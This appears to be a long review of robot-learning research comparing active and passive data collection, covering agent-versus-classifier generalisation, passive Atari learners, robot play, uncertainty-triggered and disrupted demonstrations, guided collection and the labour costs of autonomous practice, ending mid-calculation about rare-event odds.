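Researchers can control exactly which views a neural network gets. *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) studied instructions such as "find a red ball" in a simulated room containing two objects. The wrong object often shared the colour or the shape of the right one, so the network had to use both words.

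Training covered 96 of the 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, leaving out red hats, green hats, red ice lollies and green ice lollies. The network still saw hats and ice lollies in other colours, and red and green on other shapes. The test used only the four missing combinations.

Hill and colleagues trained two nearly identical networks. One was a classifier, which received the instruction and a single screenshot and answered "left" or "right". The other was an agent that started from the same view and had to walk into the correct object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the combinations in the training data, the classifier was right 95% of the time and the agent 100%. On new combinations, the classifier fell to 80%, while the agent stayed at 100%.

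The two versions differed in several ways, so this is weaker evidence for acting than it seems. The agent saw many frames for each instruction and learned from rewards, while the classifier saw one frame and learned from correct answers. During the test, the agent could also walk closer before choosing, whereas the classifier had to judge from a distance. Hill and colleagues suggest that this may explain the classifier's lower score in training.

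The study compares the agent's experience to data augmentation. If that comparison is right, a classifier should improve just as much by training on the agent's frames, labeled with the correct answers. The study didn't include such a classifier, so it can't separate the effect of seeing more views from the effect of choosing them.

Another experiment by Hill and colleagues comes closer to separating the effect of acting from that of varied views, because every learner in it acted. The agents learned to pick up ten different objects and to put three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven on the bed. The experiment used both a 3D room and a simple grid world, where the agent moves one square at a time.

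| What the agent saw | Success on practised instructions (%) | Success on new instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world from a fixed overhead view | 99 | 40 |
| Grid world from a view centred on the agent | 93 | 60 |
| 3D room in first person | 99 | 63 |

Centring the view on the agent closed most of the gap between the grid world and the 3D room. Success was still 64% when Hill and colleagues enlarged the centred view to show the whole grid at all times. This suggests that the benefit did not depend on hiding part of the grid, which might have forced the agent to remember more. They think the centred view helps because the agent always appears in the same place in the image, so a bed two squares to its left looks the same wherever the agent stands.

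All three kinds of agent chose their own movements, so self-directed movement can't explain the 20-point difference between the two grid views. A camera on somebody's head could record the same kind of view. Each condition had only five agents, and scores varied widely in both grid conditions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Variety in the objects themselves also helped. Hill and colleagues taught agents to follow instructions such as "find something that is not a box", then tested them on objects that had never appeared with "not" in training. Agents trained with 6 objects were right 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 objects and 78% with 100.

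### Does it help to know what an action did?

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, separated the effect of controlling outcomes from the effect of choosing freely. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game in which the model answers A or B twice. One copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A, and seldom for anything else. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies then learned a new task. The copy whose answers had affected its rewards improved faster in all eight pairs, by an average of 4 percentage points of expected reward.

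However, the two copies had practised different answers, because only one had an incentive to settle on B and then A. Schulz therefore wrote the answers in advance and trained both copies on them. Both received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards followed the answer sequence. That copy again learned a new task faster, although neither had chosen its answers. An accurate record of what each action led to was enough to produce an advantage.

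Schulz also trained copies with no rewards in the game, and these later learned about as fast as the copies with unrelated rewards, so in this setting a scrambled link did little harm compared with having no information. Kittens may be different, because in another of the 1970 experiments, those that had first been carried took longer to learn a simple visual reflex once they could walk than those that had always walked.

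The game has four possible answer sequences and no images. Schulz measured how fast the models learned something else afterwards. The result is good evidence that the link between action and outcome can matter by itself, but it doesn't show how much a robot would gain.

### A passive twin with the complete recordings

*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) adapted the kitten experiment to two agents learning Atari games. The active agent played and trained on recordings of its play, while the passive agent trained on the same recordings in the same order. The recordings included every screen, action and change in score, so the passive agent had the same views and the same information about what each action did.

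The passive agent generally failed to learn to play well across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

The two networks started with different random weights and so made different mistakes, and training on the recordings corrected only the active agent's. Learning passively can't be the direct cause of the passive network's worse play, because if both networks had started with identical weights, the same training would have kept them identical and they would have played equally well.

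Suppose a robot can take the covered mug in two ways. Lifting the cloth first works 80% of the time, and pulling straight at the mug works 10% of the time. The active learner starts with estimates of 60% for lifting and 30% for pulling, so it lifts, and its estimate for lifting moves towards 80%. Its passive twin happens to start with an estimate of 90% for pulling. The recordings it learns from contain almost no pulls, so nothing corrects that estimate, and the twin pulls as soon as it gets to act. If it had been acting all along, it would have pulled a few times, failed and stopped.

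Several results fit this explanation. The passive agent did better relative to the active one when the active agent took more random actions, which put more of the neglected choices into the recordings. Training the passive agent more on the same data made it worse. In another test, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, let the original keep playing without further training, and trained the copy on recordings of that play. The copy played well at first but soon got much worse in all but the easiest games.

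When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap between it and the active agent shrank substantially, and at 50% the gap disappeared. More varied recordings can also help. Ostrovski and colleagues found that training on a longer history of play narrowed the gap somewhat, and they suspect that an earlier study got good results from passive learning because its dataset was far larger.

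Recognising a mug probably depends less on this kind of fit, because the label "mug" rules out both "bowl" and "jug", whichever the network would have guessed. A game score gives the agent information only about the action taken. When Ostrovski and colleagues instead trained the passive network to copy the active network's estimates for every action, including those it hadn't taken, the gap between the two networks became much smaller and in some games vanished.

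### Learning to experiment from recordings

Passive learners can also do well at tasks that require acting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn to run experiments by imitating recordings of an expert running them.

Their main task used five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern of influences changed in every episode:

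1. The agent had five steps to experiment. At each one, it set a variable to a high or low value and saw what happened to the rest.
2. The task then named one variable, and the agent had to make it as large as possible.

In the recordings, the expert tried all five variables, worked out which influenced which, and took the best action. The learner trained only by predicting the expert's actions.

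Lampinen and colleagues made sure that D never influenced E in the training recordings, directly or through other variables, although the two could be correlated when something else affected both. In the test, D strongly influenced E, and the learner had to make E large. It came close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more often than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. The learner had acquired a way of using experimental results that worked on a relationship it had never seen.

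In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The learner tested those five even when it had never seen an experiment on that set.

The passive learner succeeded here partly because the expert in the recordings intervened on every relevant variable, and the learner could see what each intervention did. It also only had to copy good decisions, while the Atari agent had to estimate the value of actions that hardly appeared in its data. Recordings of five variables changing by themselves would also have been passive data, but they would have contained no experiments to imitate.

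The agent also has to act eventually. Results were much worse when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimenting phase from both training and testing, or replaced it with a phase in which the agent could only watch. An agent can learn from recordings which experiments to run, but it has to run them to learn the facts about a new system.

Variety also mattered. The original recordings covered 1,277 different patterns of influence, and the learner never trained on the same episode twice. When the recordings covered only 428 patterns, the learner did less well on new ones, and with 195 it did poorly.

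Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. It had to find out by experiment whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. Four worked examples in its prompt covered two of these properties, and the test used the third. Chinchilla could apply the method to the new property only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues expect further training on a model's own actions to produce more robust strategies, and they don't conclude that passive learning is as good as active learning.

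### Is a remote-controlled robot a carried kitten?

Many robots learn from demonstrations in which a person steers them. In *Embodied AI in Machine Learning*, Hoffmann and Patni (2025) compare such a robot to the carried kitten, because someone else decides where it goes and what it sees. They argue that a robot that can't try actions and see the consequences will learn inefficiently.

Hoffmann and Patni concede that a robot steered by an operator has an important advantage over the carried kitten. If the operator steers with the same motor commands that the robot will later use, the recordings contain those commands alongside the images. The carried kitten had no access to the walking kitten's muscle signals, and its own leg movements had nothing to do with what it saw. Hoffmann and Patni add that the operator needs to see roughly what the robot sees. An operator watching from across the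 room may steer around an obstacle that the robot's camera doesn't show, and the robot then can't learn what prompted the turn.

This makes the robot more like the passive Atari agent, which had the correct actions and still failed. The match isn't exact, since most such robots imitate good demonstrations, as Lampinen and colleagues' learner did, and don't estimate the value of every possible action. But Ross and colleagues showed that an imitator's errors can still compound. A skilled operator may never have tipped a mug, for example, so the robot has never been shown how to recover. Varied demonstrations would make such a gap less likely, but the most direct way to find the robot's own mistakes is to let it try, as matched experiments on real robots have done.

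## Do robots reach situations that ordinary human demonstrations miss?

A skilled operator putting mugs away by remote control rarely drops one, so the recordings contain few dropped mugs. Suppose the operator fumbles one grasp in a hundred, while a robot trained on the recordings fumbles one in five. Three hundred demonstrations then contain about three recoveries from a fumble, but the robot will need to recover about 60 times in its first 300 attempts. Another 300 demonstrations add only about three more recoveries, or none if the collectors discard untidy attempts. *Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (Kshitiz, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mistakes in human recordings depend on what happens to go wrong and how the operator responds.

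Robots that act for themselves do reach such situations, and so do people when somebody keeps disrupting their work.

Ordinary demonstrations leave out two kinds of information. They rarely show what a mug does after a gripper catches it off-centre, which a world model has to predict. They also rarely show how to pick the mug up again, which a policy has to learn. Researchers have tried to fill these gaps in several ways, which differ in who creates the unusual situation and who acts in it:

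| How the unusual situation arises | Who acts in it | What the recordings show |
|---|---|---|
| A robot attempts tasks unattended and fumbles | The robot | What happens after each movement |
| A robot reaches a point where it is unsure what to do | A person | How to finish the task from there |
| A person or a program disrupts the task | A person | How to recover and carry on |
| A person sets up a scene that the data lack | A person | How to do the task in new conditions |

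### Robots that play unattended

Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, let a robot arm play with objects on a table for up to eight hours without supervision. They wanted the data to train a world model. Collection ran in a loop:

1. A model that handles both images and text receives a picture of the table and writes an instruction, such as "put the carrot in the white bowl".
2. A vision-language-action model called π0.5 controls the robot as it attempts the task.
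3. The first model receives a new picture and writes the next instruction. If an object has drifted towards the edge of the robot's reach, it tells the robot to bring the object back.

The instructions are deliberately worded in different ways because unfamiliar phrases make the robot's behaviour less predictable. This sensitivity to wording produces missed grasps, collisions and slips that nobody has to plan, although it is a weakness in a robot with a job to do.

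For comparison, people steered the same robot through six hours of ordinary demonstrations. Yin and colleagues also recorded human play, in which the operator handled the objects without a set task. They trained a world model on each kind of data and tested it on more than 500 clips of the robot running other policies. Each model received the start of a clip and the robot's actual movements, then predicted the remaining frames. The table shows how different the predicted frames looked from the real ones, so lower numbers are better.

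| What happens in the clip | Human demonstrations, 6 hours | Human play, 6 hours | Robot play, 6 hours | Robot play, 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful grasp or placement | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.082 | 0.071 |
| Missed grasp | 0.080 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Object slides | 0.090 | 0.089 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
| Object slips | 0.090 | 0.088 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
| Object changes shape | 0.108 | 0.100 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
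| Collision | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.074 | 0.076 |

Models trained on six hours of robot play had 18% less error on missed grasps than models trained on six hours of human demonstrations, but only 2% less on successful grasps, as we would expect if demonstrations cover successes and leave out failures. Human play achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on missed grasps, so part of the benefit comes from having no set task, whoever controls the robot. On slides and slips, however, human play was barely better than demonstrations.

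Increasing robot play from 6 to 30 hours mainly improved predictions of success. The error fell by 13% on successes and 3% on missed grasps, and rose slightly on collisions. Yin and colleagues say that much of the play was repetitive. They tried a training schedule that started with footage resembling successful demonstrations and gradually gave more weight to footage that didn't. This lowered the collision error to 0.072 but raised the missed-grasp error back to 0.066. Differences this small are weak evidence without repeated training runs. Yin and colleagues also report that adding human demonstrations soon stopped helping, but they had only six hours of demonstrations, so the two kinds of data can't be compared at 30 hours.

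To compare coverage, the team converted images from the recordings into CLIP features and plotted them on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE. A person then watched the video around each point and noted what was happening. Robot play covered a much wider area of the map and included missed grasps, collisions and slips, while the human recordings clustered around successful moves. The map shows that the robot recorded different events, but it can't measure how much wider the robot's coverage was, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances.

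Training on more varied objects also helped. As the team went from using none of its object collection in training to using all of it, the error on unfamiliar objects fell by 29% for fruit and 35% for blocks. More than two-thirds of each improvement came with the first third of the objects.

Poor predictions of failure matter because engineers use world models to test and train policies. A model trained only on demonstrations often predicted that a grasp would succeed when the real gripper missed. To test the models' predictions, Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies, each 20 times on the real robot and 50 times inside each world model. The success rates predicted by the model trained on robot play correlated with the real ones at 0.88. The model trained on human play gave the worst predictions, often with blurred images. The researchers suspect that people play in ways that don't resemble how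 robot policies move, which would mean that robot play is useful partly because it includes mistakes similar to those other robots make.

Yin and colleagues also took policies trained on fewer than ten demonstrations and let them practise inside the world model. They report that this improved success on the real robot by up to 65%. The baseline is unclear because the paper measures this gain against the original policy in one place and against practice inside a demonstration-trained model in another. The result covers two tasks, with 20 real attempts for each version of a policy. Some policies that practised in the demonstration-trained model learned movements that the model wrongly counted as successes, and their performance on the real robot fell.

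Earlier systems had also used models to assign tasks to robots. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AutoRT used language models to propose tasks to a fleet of robots, and SOAR collected data in a similar way to improve its robots' ability to follow instructions.

PlayWorld's robot explores, but its play is not fully active data collection, because the world model's errors don't influence what data the robot collects. The team considered a form of novelty reward that would send the robot wherever the model was least certain. They found this hard to run reliably, because the model would need frequent updates and each update would change the reward.

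### The robot finds the difficulty and a person resolves it

Play shows what happens after a fumble, but a policy that imitated play would also learn to fumble. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the robot's own attempts only to find where it needed help. The idea goes back to Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, who proposed collecting an expert's actions in the situations that a learner's own policy reaches.

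Karli and Fitzgerald used a vision-language-action model that succeeded on 59.8% of attempts at ten simulated tasks. As the model ran, a second program monitored how uncertain the model was about its next movement and predicted when it needed help. The first time the program predicted this in each attempt, they saved the state of the simulation, and an expert completed the task from there. For comparison, they collected the same number of demonstrations of the same tasks from the usual starting positions.

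They collected new demonstrations for five tasks on which the model did badly, then tested it 50 times on each of the ten.

| Data used to update the model | All ten tasks (%) | Five tasks with new demonstrations (%) | Other five tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 59.8 | 32.0 | 87.6 |
| Original data and demonstrations from the start | 60.2 | 33.2 | 87.2 |
| Original data and demonstrations from the first uncertain point | 72.4 | 49.2 | 95.6 |
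| Original data and demonstrations from every uncertain point | 68.4 | 48.4 | 88.4 |
| Only the demonstrations from the first uncertain point | 28.4 | 0.4 | 56.4 |

The extra demonstrations from the start added only two successes in 500 attempts, while an equal number from uncertain points added 63. Demonstrating from every uncertain point took more work and brought no further benefit. Karli and Fitzgerald suggest that the first uncertain point may be where an attempt starts to go wrong, in which case a demonstration from there also covers the rest of the task.

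Before training, software rescales the robot's positions and movements according to their typical range in the data, and the size of the gain depends on which demonstrations are used to calculate that range. The 12-point advantage over passive collection appeared when Karli and Fitzgerald recalculated the range to include the new demonstrations. When they kept the original range, the model succeeded on 61.6% of attempts with active collection and 60.6% with passive collection, which isn't a reliable difference. With the recalculated range, a second version of the uncertainty program also clearly outperformed passive collection, 70.8% to 61.6%. They report the best-scoring saved version of each model, so the success rates for every method are somewhat higher than they would be in use.

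Training on the new demonstrations alone caused *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it learns from new data. Overall success fell to 28.4%. Even on the five tasks in the new demonstrations, the model succeeded only once in 250 attempts. A likely reason is that the new recordings started partway through a task, so they contained few examples of how to begin.

Karli and Fitzgerald tried to prevent this by making much smaller changes to the network. This preserved the old skills, but success on the five difficult tasks reached only 34.4%. Mixing old recordings with the new ones worked better, but the old recordings had to cover every skill worth keeping. Success on the other five tasks was 90.0% when the old recordings came from all ten tasks and 83.6% when they came only from the five difficult ones. A robot company that collects recoveries from dropped mugs therefore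 still needs its ordinary demonstrations.

All these experiments took place in simulation, where the expert can return to the exact moment the model became uncertain. On a real robot, a person would have to take over on the spot or recreate the scene.

### A person disrupts the task

Kshitiz and colleagues deliberately created difficulties instead of waiting for a robot to find them. While one person steered the robot through a task, another kept interfering, for example by taking packed groceries out of a box, blocking a space or changing the goal. The operator had to continue from the resulting scene without restarting. In simulation, a program did the interfering. The disrupter could make any change the operator could reverse.

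This lets operators show how to recover from mistakes they never made. The recordings also don't depend on one policy's weaknesses, so engineers can reuse them to train another policy. But the disrupter has to guess what will go wrong, whereas Karli and Fitzgerald's robot shows it.

The team measured variety by what it calls *connected behavioural coverage*. They divided the recordings into segments in which the robot moved one object, noted where the object started and finished, and counted the different moves:

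coverage = number of distinct pairs (u, v) with u ≠ v

Here u is the object and its location at the start of a segment, and v is the same object and its location at the end. A box of crackers can be in four places, the table or any of three trays, which allows 4 × 3 = 12 moves. The box appeared in all four places in both kinds of recording, but ordinary demonstrations contained only three of the moves, while disrupted ones contained seven, counting repeated moves once.

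In equal hours of simulated packing, disrupted demonstrations contained 85 distinct moves, compared with 54 in ordinary ones. With real groceries, the counts were 125 and 72. Most of the difference remained when the researchers considered only locations that occurred in both sets, so the extra moves didn't come only from objects being in new places. According to the fitted trends for real packing, doubling the recording time adds about 29% more distinct moves with disruptions and 11% without.

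This measure leaves out how the robot grips or turns an object, so it doesn't directly count recoveries from slips. It also tends to rise whenever somebody keeps moving objects around, whether or not the new moves are useful. Success rates are a better test of whether the moves are useful.

Kshitiz and colleagues used about six hours of each kind of recording for *midtraining*, an extra stage between a model's general training and its training for a particular job. They started with π0.5, the model family that controlled the robot in PlayWorld. The model trained on disrupted demonstrations succeeded 69.7% of the time over 20 simulated packing tasks with 50 attempts each, compared with 54.7% for the model trained on ordinary demonstrations. On long tasks with goals and layouts that weren't in the training data, the rates were 57.6% and 39.2%.

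The advantage depended on having enough data. The next table shows success on the 12 out-of-distribution tasks.

| Hours of recordings | Ordinary demonstrations (%) | Disrupted demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16.5 | 6.0 |
| 1.3 | 26.8 | 43.2 |
| 2.6 | 46.5 | 60.3 |
| 5.2 | 58.7 | 69.3 |

With only 39 minutes of recordings, ordinary demonstrations worked better. From 1.3 hours onwards, disrupted demonstrations worked better, and 2.6 hours of disrupted demonstrations did slightly better than 5.2 hours of ordinary ones. Hacohen and colleagues found something similar when choosing images to label, where typical examples were more useful at first and unusual ones later.

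The results were similar on three real two-armed robots, which packed groceries, took apart Lego structures and folded clothes. Across five tasks with 20 attempts each, the models trained on disrupted demonstrations succeeded 60 times, and those trained on ordinary ones succeeded 19 times.

In one recording of the simulated robots, the model trained on ordinary demonstrations closed its gripper 23 times near a can of tuna without lifting it. From the same starting position, the model trained on disrupted demonstrations picked up the can, passed it to its second gripper and packed it. Models trained on disrupted demonstrations also benefited more from extra time. Of their attempts still unfinished after four minutes, 12.0% succeeded by the sixth minute, compared with 4.6% for models trained on ordinary demonstrations.

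Varying the robot's movements without new recordings didn't have the same effect. The team tested a method that trains on ordinary demonstrations but allows more variation in movement where the right action is uncertain. It succeeded on 64.0% of attempts at out-of-distribution tasks, compared with 62.7% for ordinary training and 79.2% for training on disrupted demonstrations. The extra movements need to help the robot complete the task, and recordings of successful recoveries show which ones do.

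Two other factors contributed to the results. A planner told the robot which step to do next. Without step-by-step instructions in training and testing, success on long out-of-distribution tasks fell from 57.6% to 20.0%. The model also received a record of its last two seconds of movement, which helps it distinguish a first approach to an object from a failed grasp. Without that record, success fell to 41.6%. The simulated comparison used only one training run for each kind of data, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between runs.

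General knowledge from a much larger model didn't replace this training. The team let OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra control the Lego robot directly, with pictures from human demonstrations as guidance. It planned the steps correctly but completed the task in only one of nine runs, and that run took 88 minutes. The gripper often closed beside a brick, or twisted joined bricks instead of pulling them apart.

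The disrupted demonstrations also made the robot's own practice more productive, because a robot that can recover from trouble completes more attempts and so has more good examples to learn from. Kshitiz and colleagues let both simulated models attempt the long out-of-distribution tasks, then trained each one on its successes mixed with its original data. Collecting 50 successes per task took an average of 160 attempts for the model trained on disrupted demonstrations and 3,810 for the other. After this training, the first model's success rate rose from 57.6% to 73.2%, and the second's from 39.2% to 52.0%. In real grocery packing, the model trained on disrupted demonstrations took 28 attempts to collect 20 successes, and the other took 82. The first improved from 12 to 17 successes out of 20, while the second stayed at 4.

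### Telling people what to record next

People can also widen the data without a disrupter if they know what is missing. In *EgoGuide* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026), people record demonstrations with a handheld gripper instead of a robot. Before each recording, a headset displays scores from 0 to 100 for how unfamiliar the gripper's view, the wider scene and the gripper's position are relative to earlier recordings. If the scores are low, the person can move the objects, start from another angle or start recording halfway through a task.

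Xu and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on guided and on unguided recordings, then tested each policy in 20 attempts on a real robot.

| Task | 200 demonstrations, unguided (%) | 200, guided (%) | 400, unguided (%) | 400, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube in a box | 40 | 65 | 70 | 100 |
| Sort two peppers into trays | 10 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Put garlic in a drawer and close it | 0 | 15 | 0 | 50 |

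On the pepper task, 200 guided demonstrations worked as well as 400 unguided ones. Guidance added an average of 4.3 seconds to each recording, a noticeable increase when most recordings last less than ten seconds, but guided collection still gave better results for the same total time.

The familiarity scores may not explain all of the improvement. Guided collection increased the spread of image features by only 3% to 5%, which seems too little to account for a rise from 0% to 50% on the garlic task. The option to start demonstrations halfway through the task may have mattered more, because it provided more training data on the later steps. This would fit the RECALL results, where the useful demonstrations also started partway through.

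The headset's scores show what the dataset lacks, but not whether the robot would benefit from having it. An unfamiliar tablecloth scores highly even if the robot already ignores tablecloths. Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate that benefit for conditions such as lighting, camera position and table height:

1. Start with a set of demonstrations in which each condition varies separately.
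2. Remove the demonstrations that vary one condition, such as lighting.
3. Return them in stages, training and testing a new policy each time.
4. Fit a curve to the success rates and extend it to predict the effect of recording more.
5. Repeat this for the other conditions, then record more of whichever has the steepest predicted rise.

The curve has the form

success rate = 1 − a × (n + m)^b

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary the chosen condition, m is the number of other demonstrations, and the fit determines a and b, with b below zero. Suppose a policy currently succeeds 56% of the time. If its curves predict 62% after 100 more demonstrations with varied lighting and 58% after 100 with varied table heights, the next recordings should vary the lighting.

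The team usually grouped conditions in pairs to reduce the number of policies it had to train. Over five simulated tasks with 100 new demonstrations, this method had an average success rate of 66.9%, compared with 55.4% when the new demonstrations were divided equally among all conditions and 58.5% when they all went to the condition with the lowest success rate. On real robots, using the curves improved success by up to 26% over the other strategies. However, the team tested each real-robot policy only about 15 times, so a single success changes its score by almost seven percentage points.

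Drawing the curves takes a lot of robot time because each point requires testing a separate policy. Zha and colleagues found a substitute that takes less robot time. They compare pictures from the training data with pictures of the scenes where the robot will work. If the policy's network represents the two sets similarly, the policy probably needs little more data for those scenes. Using this comparison to guide data collection worked nearly as well as using real tests.

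Active selection can also reduce the number of tests. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested a robot arm 2,331 times on three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's position. They used these results to check how many tests a statistical model needed to predict the robot's score accurately in every condition. They started with 30 random tests, then repeatedly added the test predicted to be most informative. With a limit of 100 tests, this method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

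Liao and colleagues found that the positions where a robot scored worst weren't better places to add demonstrations. In some positions, performance fell after the robot trained on extra demonstrations. In simulations by Zha and colleagues, recording more of the worst condition also helped much less than using scaling curves to choose what to record. A low score can mean that the robot lacks examples, or that the position is hard for it however many examples it has. Waymo's researchers faced the same problem with distant cars that returned too few laser points to identify. A single policy's score isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but a scaling curve can help because it shows how much the robot has improved with each batch of examples so far.

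## What does active collection cost, and what does it distort?

A person who steers a robot through putting a mug away also notices whether the mug fell over and returns it to the worktop. When the robot practises alone, engineers have to build equipment and software to do both jobs, which can take more work than giving the demonstrations would have.

Active collection also overrepresents rare situations, so a network trained on the data may predict them too often.

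### From laundry to a roll of tape

*So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues, 2024) tested a simple way for a robot to gather its own training data. A policy learns from a few human demonstrations, then attempts the task by itself. A program keeps the successful attempts, and a new policy trains on these and the demonstrations.

Mirchandani and colleagues divided human effort into supervision, which is mostly time spent demonstrating, and environment design, which includes creating ways to reset the scene, detect success and prevent damage. Many researchers hoped that mixing demonstrations with autonomous practice would require little of either. The team sketched the trade-off between the two as a curve and did not measure it in hours, but their search for a suitable task shows where the effort goes.

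One team wanted to test a robot on a useful task such as folding laundry. But a robot can learn from its own successes only if it already succeeds fairly often, and for laundry that takes a great many demonstrations, so the team settled for folding one sock. After 250 demonstrations, the robot succeeded about 30% of the time, and the team could not build a reliable success detector. A network trained on 200 demonstrations and about 700 hand-labelled attempts still misjudged around 15% of outcomes.

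When most attempts fail, the share of failures among the accepted attempts is higher than that error rate. Suppose the robot succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and the detector misjudges 15% of successes and 15% of failures. The detector then accepts, on average, 25.5 successes and 10.5 failures, so 29% of the attempts labeled as successes in the new training data are failures.

The team then tried hanging an oven mitt on a hook, where a simple colour check could detect success. But the success rate of an unchanged policy dropped over several hundred attempts in a day, and recovered after the mitt had rested for several hours. They suspect that constant handling had slightly deformed the mitt. About once in 100 attempts, it also fell out of reach or got stuck under the hook, so they tied it to a string that the robot could pull. Without the string, somebody would have had to keep watch, because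 at a 1% failure rate the chance of getting through 100 resets without help is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%.

In the end, the experiments used rigid objects. A real robot hung a roll of tape on a hook and put a nut on a peg, and a simulated robot did five other tasks.

### Three demonstrations or a hundred attempts

These tasks made resets and success detection easy, so the team could test whether autonomous practice reduced the need for demonstrations. The middle column shows the effect of adding the largest number of autonomous successes the team tried, between 100 and 500 depending on the task.

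| Task | Number of demonstrations (few / more) | Few demonstrations (%) | Few demonstrations plus robot successes (%) | More demonstrations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hang tape on a hook (real) | 20 / 50 | 44 | 46 | 80 |
| Put a nut on a peg (real) | 50 / 100 | 44 | 64 | 53 |
| Fit a square nut | 10 / 50 | 15.5 | 16 | 44.5 |
| Put a soup can in a basket | 2 / 5 | 16.5 | 45.5 | 54.5 |
| Put a book in a caddy | 2 / 5 | 40.5 | 33 | 51.5 |
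| Stack bowls on a plate | 2 / 5 | 50.5 | 54 | 83 |
| Put a red mug on a plate | 2 / 5 | 58 | 82.5 | 79 |

More demonstrations worked better than the robot's own data on five of the seven tasks. For the soup can, the book and the bowls, three extra demonstrations beat 100 autonomous successes. The robot's own data did better for the mug and for the nut on the peg, but neither lead is reliable. With 100 trials per policy, the 11-point lead on the nut is about 1.6 times its standard error.

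Repeating the loop helped on some tasks. Success with the soup can rose from 16.5% to 78% over three rounds, compared with 54.5% from five demonstrations. But success with the square nut fell from 44.5% to 35% over four rounds. The robot still moved the nut almost every time but became worse at fitting it.

Part of the distortion comes from keeping only successful attempts. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts when a mug starts in an easy position and 10% when it starts in a hard one. If both positions are equally common, hard positions make up half of the attempts but only a ninth of the new training data, so the robot mostly practises what it can already do.

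Mirchandani and colleagues gave more weight to unfamiliar moments in the robot's successful attempts, with inconsistent results. Having people demonstrate the task from starting positions where the robot had failed worked better. These demonstrations improved the policy more than an equal number from random positions, but the robot's own successes near the positions where it had failed were no more useful than its other successes. Karli and Fitzgerald's robot was also most useful for finding difficulties that a person then resolved.

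Autonomous successes broadened the data when the team changed the scene. Trained on 50 demonstrations, the robot hung the tape 13% of the time from positions outside the original range. Adding 50 of its own successes from such positions raised this to 23%. Adding 50 successes with a different roll of tape raised success with that roll from 27% to 51%. But someone first had to set up the new conditions, and the robot had to succeed in them occasionally to produce any successes to add.

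Each policy in the study learned a single task and started without pretraining, so autonomous practice may work better with today's pretrained models.

### Counting the hours

*Zetta-RSR* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from pretrained vision-language-action models and reported how long people worked. In this system, an AI agent tests the model in simulation to find where it fails. It then writes small control programs that adjust the robot's position, interrupt a risky movement or take over a step. Four real robots attempt the tasks with the agent's help, and the model trains on the successful attempts.

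Two operators spent four eight-hour days recording 600 demonstrations of five household tasks. This took 64 person-hours, including resets and breaks, or an average of 6.4 minutes of work for each 2.4-minute demonstration. The robots collected 600 successful recordings in six hours under one supervisor, an average of 36 seconds of human time per recording. Simulation supplied another 600.

| Person-hours | 600 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations plus robot and simulated data |
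|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating | 64 | 32 |
| Supervising the robots | 0 | 6 |
| Preparing and debugging the simulation | 0 | not recorded |
| Recorded total | 64 | 38 |

Recorded labour fell by 41%, or 26 hours. The saving disappears if preparing the simulation took 26 hours or more, which is plausible for a new system. A company could spread that preparation over many later tasks, but a team that needs only these five tasks could not.

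Zheng and colleagues also say the system used six extra hours of human effort to gather data equivalent to 48 hours of human collection. They get 48 by multiplying the 1,200 new recordings, half of which are simulated, by the average length of a demonstration. They acknowledge in the appendix that the figure measures the volume of data, not the labour saved.

The robot data improved the model. π0.5 had an average success rate of 68.4% after training on 600 demonstrations and 82.8% after training on the mixed collection. In out-of-distribution tests, the rates were 46.8% and 66.8%. The agent still helped in 21.5% of attempts, but the retrained model averaged 79.2% overall and 64.4% in out-of-distribution tests with the agent's monitoring and recovery switched off.

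The hours may not correspond to the best score. Zheng and colleagues' detailed results list 82.8% for a mix of one demonstration to three simulated and three real recordings. The collection in the table above has a ratio of one to two to two, for which they list 75.2%. If supervision grew in proportion, the higher score took about 41 person-hours instead of 38. Both scores are higher than the score from 600 demonstrations, and both took less recorded work.

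This result is more favourable to autonomous collection than what Mirchandani and colleagues found, but it doesn't refute their point about environment design, because it leaves out the largest environment-design cost. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, says autonomous collection shifts labour from demonstrations to equipment, outcome checks and risk control. It recommends measuring improvement per hour of human or robot time, since more hours of recordings may add nothing new.

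### A hazard that seems 111 times as likely

Suppose broken mugs appear in 0.1% of the scenes a household robot will meet, and active collection raises their share of the training data to 10%. The odds of a broken mug are then

odds in the home = 0.001 / 0.999 = 1/999

odds in the training data = 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9

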